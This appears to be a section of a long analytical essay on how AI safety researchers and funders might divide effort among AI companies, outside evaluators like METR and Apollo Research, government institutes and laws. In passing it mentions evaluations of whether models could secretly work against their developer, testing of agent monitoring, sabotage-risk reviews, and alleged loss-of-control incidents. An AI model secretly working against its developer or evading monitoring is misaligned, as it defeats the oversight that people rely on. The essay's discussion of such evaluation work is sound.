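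### Whether Google DeepMind can be changed

Some of Xu's readers thought Anthropic deserved its popularity. One expected strong researchers to gain from working together, and guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams much more computing power per researcher. This reader added that even someone who cared more about influence than research might prefer Anthropic, because Google DeepMind is larger and more bureaucratic.

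The reader who hoped to make Anthropic the one good developer had spent at least tens of hours studying the cultures of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and how to influence them. This reader thought a company's official decision-making procedures are fake by default, meaning that the company mostly follows ordinary incentives regardless of them. The reader believed Google DeepMind had too many people, and too few who understood this problem, for anyone to fix it there. The reader thought Anthropic had the same problem but could possibly improve, because enough of its leaders and staff shared the reader's concern about catastrophe.

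This reader also said that to show it had become good enough, Anthropic would have to use up some of its public standing explaining why the danger is hard to remove. It would also need explicit plans to campaign, at least in some circumstances, for a worldwide halt of 20 years or more.

Amodei's call in September 2026 for companies to slow down partly meets the first demand. But Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft federal law under which the American government could halt a model's training only by proving an imminent risk in court, and each order would expire after 45 days. Proposing such a law is very different from campaigning for a 20-year halt, so Anthropic still doesn't meet this reader's standard.

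Other readers defended Google DeepMind. One said that its policy team had written more about international cooperation than Anthropic's, and that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported an international AI research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. That reader conceded that Google controls the company and might ignore both the policy team and Hassabis. Another argued that published alignment research is useful wherever it comes from, and that a few more researchers at Google DeepMind would neither fix nor worsen the race between companies.

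Events in 2026 gave the pessimists some support. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #166* that Google signed a contract letting the American military use its models for any lawful purpose, and agreed to change or remove safety barriers on request. He says Google faced no deadline or pressure, whereas Anthropic had refused similar terms under heavy pressure. But Google DeepMind also tightened its safety framework that spring. Its safety staff may have some influence over how the company tests models but very little over whom Google sells them to. If so, researchers would have reason to join for the technical work, but not in the hope of changing Google's strategy.

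### Eight or nine in ten

In a July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin raised the possibility that, contrary to the usual advice, people worried about AI should join the most reckless company where they could still be happy and productive, because they would make more difference there. Holden Karnofsky, his guest, thought this was a legitimate approach for a minority, so he suggested that eight or nine in ten join the most responsible company and the rest go elsewhere.

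He argued that people often do better work among colleagues who share their aims. Someone who wants to develop a difficult new method needs such colleagues more than someone who wants to push a company to adopt obvious precautions. He had the impression that people who had gone to the company that needed them more had come away disappointed, and he predicted that anyone who joined a company with no safety staff would have a terrible time.

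Karnofsky also wanted hiring to be easier for careful companies. If good researchers prefer careful employers, other companies have a selfish reason to become more careful. He thought it would be extremely bad if more than half of the best safety people went to the worst companies, because a company could then attract more of them by being reckless.

His remaining argument was that most companies want someone to do good safety work, so when safety staff leave, they replace them with people who were making models more capable. A safety researcher who joins such a company may therefore free one of these people to return to capabilities work. Suppose that half the time the newcomer takes a place that a transferred colleague would have filled, and that the colleague would have been 60 per cent as useful. On average, the newcomer then adds only 0.7 of a researcher to the company's safety work,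 and half a person returns to capabilities work.

These arguments support sending most safety researchers to the careful company, but not eight or nine in ten. A six-to-four split would also keep the majority away from the worst companies. A careful company like Anthropic could also fill an empty safety post with another applicant. The hiring advantage gives a company a reason to stay careful only if researchers would go elsewhere once it stopped being careful. If eight or nine in ten joined Anthropic out of habit, it could drop another pledge without losing many of them.

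Karnofsky worked at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. He didn't name it as the most responsible company, but many listeners would have named it. He told them to judge his reasons rather than trust him. He also called the numbers a rough guide and said that when it is hard to tell which job would do more good, people should go where they will thrive.

### Ten people at every company

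Wiblin preferred to first ensure that every company that might train a frontier model has at least a few people who can raise concerns and argue for cheap safety methods developed elsewhere. Everyone else can then go where they do their best work. His rule differs from Karnofsky's mainly when a company has no such people, which could happen under Karnofsky's rule because the one or two in ten who go elsewhere could all end up at the same place.

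Both men were drawing on an essay by Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research. *Ten people on the inside* (2025) imagines a rushed company that talks about AI risk without taking it seriously, but employs ten people who do. They have little political capital, and the company lets them work only as long as that is easier than firing them. Shlegeris thought ten such people would be much better than none, and could still substantially reduce the danger if they were thoughtful about it.

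He described two ways this could happen. In the first, a single irresponsible company has a clear lead, and careful companies further behind should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader's ten people could use. In the second, several companies are about level and some of them are careless. The ten should then try to stop their own company from causing a disaster and leave general research to people elsewhere. In both cases, most of the people worried about AI would work outside the careless company, so the ten would mainly help by getting it to use outsiders' work.

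Several readers thought Shlegeris was too hopeful. One with experience at Google doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much, because almost any useful change makes someone else's job harder. Others warned that a company might keep its teams from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about AI, or leave its most important project to a small trusted group. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual energy and political skill.

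They also disagreed about how much of the company's computing power the ten would get. Shlegeris sometimes imagined 3 per cent. The reader with experience at Google thought that if the company had 1,000 researchers, the ten would get less than their proportional 1 per cent, perhaps 0.3 per cent. But the same reader thought 0.3 per cent was enough for useful safety work, so this disagreement affects how much the ten could do more than whether they should be there.

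Based on the counts, a minimum of ten per developer would probably not take many people. Google DeepMind and OpenAI already have more than ten, even in the narrow count. Meta would need five more and xAI seven or eight, so about 13 newcomers could bring both up to ten. If a hundred researchers followed Karnofsky's rule, ten to 20 of them would be available for this, so his rule and Wiblin's would lead to nearly the same result. The Chinese developers near the frontier would be much harder to cover. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had no such staff, they would need 30 people between them, and few of the researchers in this debate could expect to be hired there or to have much influence.

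Keeping a minimum presence also requires people to stay when they are unhappy. Shlegeris usually advises safety staff against leaving a company that has very few of them, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to put sensible precautions in place that one more person adds much less. But he thinks Anthropic could be a good place to do research that other companies could use.

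Yet staff have influence partly because they can leave. Wiblin argues that objections from inside companies have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved, partly because companies fear that unhappy staff will make it harder to keep and hire others. If managers knew that the ten would never resign, they could ignore them more safely. A company with a hundred safety staff can lose several in protest and still have a working team, but each resignation from a team of ten removes a tenth of it.

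### Carlsmith's choice

Joe Carlsmith had thought about the concentration of talent at Anthropic but still joined the company in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the dangers of advanced AI. At Anthropic he would help write the description of the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and he thought his training in philosophy suited him unusually well to the job. He also wanted to see from the inside how companies make the decisions he had been writing about.

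He took seriously the objection that such a document may not matter much, because better instructions would do little good if most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey them. He still thought the work was worth trying, and the company had plenty of other safety work if it turned out not to suit him.

Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future, and said that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

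He accepted that Anthropic was already absorbing a large share of the field's talent. People who work together may come to think alike and become less willing to criticise their employer, and the whole field suffers if that one company fails. Xu had raised a related worry that if an AI company caused a serious but survivable disaster, the public might distrust everyone who had worked there, as some environmentalists distrust people who worked for oil companies. If most safety researchers had worked at that company, most of the field could lose the public's trust.

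Carlsmith chose to add to the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic because this particular job was better for him there than anywhere else. That reason applies to very few people. A researcher whose skills are equally useful at Google DeepMind can't rely on it, and has to weigh the drawbacks Carlsmith listed against whatever extra they would achieve at Anthropic.

He also settled in advance that Anthropic would have to approve his writing about his work there, but that he could publish anything else as his own opinion. He would treat the failure of this arrangement as a strong reason to leave. Others may have less freedom. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that AI companies discourage current staff from talking publicly about extinction risk, mostly through social pressure, and that staff sometimes lack permission to do so, especially at Anthropic. If so, moving outspoken people there quiets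 the public debate, even if they do excellent research.

### A hundred colleagues or five

Suppose a researcher has job offers from two companies, one with 100 safety staff and one with five. The company with the large team has a 40 per cent chance of being the one that matters, and the other has a 20 per cent chance. The researcher would get half as much done on the small team, which has fewer good colleagues and less computing power. The large team is therefore four times as attractive, because its company is twice as likely to matter and the researcher would get twice as much done there.

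But the small team has more useful work left to do. On the curve used earlier, with k (the amount of useful work available) at 50, the next person on a team of five adds 6.7 times as much as the next person on a team of 100. Dividing 6.7 by four gives about 1.7, so the researcher would do 1.7 times as much good by joining the small team. Each row of the table changes one fact and leaves the others as they were:

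| Change to the example | Good done at the small team for each unit done at the large one |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| Every company has twice as much useful safety work (k = 100) | 0.6 |
| The researcher gets only a quarter as much done at the small team | 0.8 |
| Half the benefit of safety work at each company reaches the other | 0.5 |
| A safety team achieves nothing until it has ten people | 0 |
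| The large team would otherwise hire someone half as useful | 3.3 |

Four of the five changes in the table reverse the choice. The large team becomes better once only about 14 per cent of the benefit of safety work reaches the other company, because the researcher can then help the small company from outside while working with better colleagues. A researcher who mainly develops methods, and whose employer will publish them, should therefore usually join the large team. Someone who would review releases or monitor training runs has a much stronger reason to join the small one, because little of that work benefits the other company.

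The row about a minimum of ten people applies to a researcher who decides alone. If four others would join at the same time, the small team would reach ten and begin to achieve something, so a group of friends might be right to join together even if each would be right to refuse the job alone.

Replacement is the hardest factor to estimate. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote before joining a developer's safety team, observes that far more people want these jobs than the companies can hire, so the next candidate may be nearly as good. 80,000 Hours gives this argument less weight, because an offer is some evidence that the person would do the job better than the runner-up. The table also leaves out what the runner-up does next. If they went to the small team instead, the loss from taking the job at the large one would be much smaller than the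 last row suggests.

Before accepting, the researcher could ask former members of the small team whether managers had ever delayed a release because of their objections. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that changing a whole company's priorities is much harder than changing the views of one's own team, and gives the 2024 resignations at OpenAI as an example. If nobody on the small team can name a decision they changed, the estimate that the researcher would get half as much done there is probably too high. If the true figure is below about 30 per cent, the large team is the better choice.

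Publishing rules can differ between teams at the same company. When the new recruit wrote, Anthropic's team studying the inner workings of models generally didn't collaborate with outsiders or discuss unpublished research, while its alignment science team worked with outsiders more freely. Since even this little transfer can change the answer, the researcher should ask the specific team what it has published in the past year and how long approval took.

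## Safety work that does not depend on who leads

Someone who can't tell which company will matter can also work for none of them. Outside evaluators, government institutes, laws and openly published research can all make AI safer whichever developer leads.

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic does 1 unit of good if Anthropic is the company that matters, and none otherwise. At the 29 per cent chance worked out earlier, the researcher does 0.29 units of good on average. A researcher whose work reaches every developer would do slightly more good even if they were only 30 per cent as effective. The comparison therefore depends on how much less effective researchers are outside Anthropic, and on whether their work reaches every developer.

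### Evaluators inside the companies

METR gives AI models long tasks in programming, research and computer security to see what they can do without human help. It also reviews developers' own reports on risk. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes a 2026 risk assessment that involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Featured Research* also lists xAI among the companies that have given it access. This small organisation has therefore worked with the five American developers with the most computing power, which no researcher employed by one of them could do.

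Evaluators used to do much of their testing shortly before a model's release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had also given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught July's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also can't reveal many other risks, because they depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

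In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and Altman matched the promise. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. In the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

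By mid-October six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and could use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic said it couldn't veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public.

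OpenAI announced four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table sets out the main arrangements at both companies:

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
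| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six staff for four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training | Model versions and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

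Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought that the terms fell short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes another critic, Sydney Von Arx, who pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

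Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an evaluator learns less from interviews if staff think they could be fired for speaking openly.

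### Whether outsiders can know enough

Critics argue that outside bodies can't see unreleased models, can't afford the computing power to study them, and depend on the goodwill of the companies they judge. The best recent evidence on these points is METR's work at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks with internal data on released and unreleased models, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Different ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

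So outsiders can learn a lot about unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's assessment covered three such models whose training had finished since July. But the public could check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing what was driving the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, and an evaluator who has seen the evidence in private is more useful than one who has seen nothing, though the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

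METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also thought the company's public report understated how fast progress was accelerating.

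Anthropic gave METR much more access in October despite the criticism in May. This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company without losing access, though Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares and was under heavy public pressure to accept scrutiny. A company under less pressure might restrict a critical evaluator's access.

Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough to restrain Anthropic, partly because it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies and some of its staff have close friends among them. METR also has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes what they find, so Amodei's comparison with banking makes his proposal look stronger than it is.

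Money creates a similar problem. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. It also notes that a group of evaluators has publicly called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess. A funder could help by paying for assessments that developers now pay for.

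But more money may not be enough. Beth Barnes, the chief executive of METR, told Business Insider that the organization had struggled to hire enough researchers even after raising funds. If other evaluators have the same problem, some of the hundred researchers in the earlier examples could help them more than another grant would.

The objection that outside evaluators lack access was much weaker by November 2026 than in 2025. However, evaluators still depend on developers to let them in. Work on outside evaluation keeps its value if Google DeepMind overtakes Anthropic, but loses much of it if the next leader refuses them access.

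### Institutes and laws

Government institutes depend less on developers for money. They can also use classified knowledge, which matters when testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI has worked with the British and American institutes. Neither institute needs a developer's permission to study an open-weight model. In September 2025, the American institute published tests of models from DeepSeek, a company where few Western safety researchers could expect to work.

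The UK AI Security Institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model before release, so it relies on voluntary agreements, much as METR does. Government institutes also depend on who governs. In 2025, Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Someone who moves effort from a company to a government institute therefore faces political uncertainty instead of market uncertainty.

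A law can bind a developer that would never invite evaluators in. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks. The rules include a requirement that developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

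These rules apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but the Act still binds it. The Act would also bind a company founded in 2028, whereas researchers and evaluators would need time to build a relationship with a newcomer. The rules have less force over internal models, like the one mainly responsible for July's break-in. In late 2026, the Commission had held its powers for only a few months, so it was too early to tell how firmly it would use them.

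Illinois has passed a law on audits of large AI developers. When audits are required, a developer cannot choose whether outsiders examine it. How much the public then learns depends on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and what the developer may redact. Evaluators have been negotiating these points with Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord that leading American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also promises outside auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary.

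Governments can also sue developers after something goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The threat of such lawsuits may make every developer more careful, but it protects least against the worst disasters, because those might leave nobody able to sue.

### Research that anyone can use

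Openly published research can help any developer that chooses to use it, including those that no evaluator has visited. A university or charity doesn't need a company's approval to publish, and it can study questions that companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on keeping control of a model that may be hostile, but they note that academics and charities were already exploring the subject. They suggest that funders support different approaches from the companies' own, because funders who ignore what companies are likely to do may duplicate their work.

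Outsiders lack the strongest models and the computing power to run large experiments. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 ease the first problem, because a university group can examine them in full if someone pays for the computing.

Governments could jointly fund safety research. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) consider an international project that would give safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They warn that the project might struggle to obtain the models, and that drawing safety researchers away from the leading developers may not be worthwhile. Several of them worked for those developers and so may have had an interest in keeping the researchers there, but the concern is sound. Developers would lose least if the project hired from the largest safety teams.

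### Spreading over assumptions

Researchers at different companies can still all be wrong in the same way if they share the same assumptions. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, recommended spreading research across different assumptions about future AI. Researchers who expect it to resemble today's systems tend to run experiments on those systems, while those who don't have more reason to work from first principles or look for safer designs. She thought that safety researchers in industry assumed more similarity than those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for theoretical work. The institute's research was controversial, but she valued it because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

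Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that future systems will be similar enough for today's methods to work. Five teams rely on this, and each has a 30 per cent chance of solving some safety problem if it is true and no chance if it is false. The chance that at least one succeeds is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 0.58

Adding teams at other companies can never raise this above 0.70, because they all fail together if the assumption is wrong. If one of the five instead works on methods for unfamiliar systems, and has a 30 per cent chance of success only if the future systems are unfamiliar, the total becomes

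0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁴) + 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.62

Moving the fifth team is worthwhile as long as its chance of success in its own scenario is above about 17 per cent. But if the decisive systems are 90 per cent likely to resemble familiar ones, keeping all five teams on familiar systems gives a 75 per cent chance of success, and moving one gives 71 per cent. People who expect the decisive systems within three years have more reason to think they will resemble familiar ones than people planning for 2047, so they have less reason to diversify in this way.

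Events since 2017 support both sides. Krakovna wrote mostly about AI agents that learn by trial and error, and her post doesn't mention language models, which soon became the leading kind of AI. Yet the method in one of her examples, the paper on learning from human feedback, later worked well on language models. A safety method can remain useful after a large change in the technology, but it would have been hard to predict which one would.

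Companies have a reason to study the systems they already sell, so research based on other assumptions will probably need outside money. Krakovna suggested that funders could reject weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. This would give unusual ideas a better chance than a panel whose members share the same assumptions would.

### The value of being able to move

Much safety work has to happen inside a company, and some of it can follow the lead when it changes. Let p be the chance that today's leader still leads when it matters. Effort tied to that company is then worth p. Suppose movable effort always ends up at the actual leader but loses a share c of its productivity, because people who may have to leave learn less about any one company. It is worth 1 − c, so being able to move pays when

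c < 1 − p

If the chance that today's leader will be leading when the decisive systems arrive (p) is 0.5, and the share of productivity lost by keeping effort movable (c) is 0.2, movable effort is worth 0.8 and tied effort 0.5. The advantage depends on how many years away those systems are. With a 20 per cent chance each year that the leader loses its place, p is 0.8 after one year, and the two kinds of effort are equally good. After ten years p is about 0.25, and movable effort is better even if it loses almost three-quarters of its productivity.

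The comparison overstates the value of movable effort, because people may not recognise the new leader or may not get in. With p at 0.5, if they reach the new leader only half the time when the lead has changed, their effort is worth 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Movable effort is still the better choice as long as they succeed more than a quarter of the time.

Safety work is hard to move between developers, mainly because people at a company take time to trust newcomers. METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage risk for Anthropic in October 2025 and tested Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents in March 2026, months before six METR employees began working inside the company. Apollo Research had also done joint research with OpenAI before agreeing on the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). An evaluator that has worked only with Anthropic would have to start almost from the beginning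 at xAI. Staff who trust one evaluator enough to report a problem may not trust its replacement, especially after colleagues have lost their jobs.

The value of c therefore depends on preparation. An evaluator that already has agreements with three developers can send more people to one of them fairly quickly. A safety researcher who publishes and knows people at other companies can also move more easily. Funders who want to be able to shift effort between developers have to pay for some of these relationships before they need them, by supporting small projects at companies that aren't currently in front.

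### Terms a funder could set

A funder can build some of this flexibility into its grants by limiting their length and setting review dates. Suppose the leader again has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced each year, and each move loses half a year's work. Over ten years, effort that never moves achieves about 50 per cent of what it would if it were always at the leading developer. With a review every three years it achieves about 77 per cent, and with a review every year about 91 per cent. The gain from frequent reviews shrinks if rebuilding trust takes longer than six months. Very short grants would also make it hard to hire good people.

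A sensible compromise might be a three-year grant with a brief review each year and a guaranteed final six months of funding, so that staff have time to find other work. Open Philanthropy wrote good questions for the review of its 2017 grant to OpenAI. A funder could also decide in advance which events would bring a review forward, and what it would probably do:

| Event | Likely response |
|---|---|
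| A rival leads on a chosen measure for six months | Start new work at the rival and let the existing grant run its course |
| The developer weakens a written safety commitment | Ask for reasons before making the next payment |
| The developer withdraws evaluators' access or punishes staff for talking to them | Send new money to outside bodies |
| An evaluator finds a risk report inadequate and the developer doesn't correct it | Pay for a second assessment |
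| Half the safety team leaves within a year | Offer to support the people who left |

The six-month condition keeps a funder from chasing every new model. Someone who followed all nine changes of leading company on Epoch's index up to June 2026 would have spent much of the time moving, even though no rival of OpenAI stayed in front for six months. Six months would be too long to wait if automated research made a short lead permanent, so people who expect that should choose a shorter period or keep some effort at each likely leader.

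Fixed conditions can also give companies a reason to make vaguer promises, if funders punish them for weakening written ones. The events should therefore start a review, in which people who can look at the circumstances decide whether to withdraw. A funder that withdrew automatically would have left Anthropic over its dropped pledge and OpenAI over the dismissals, and ended 2026 with no presence at either company.
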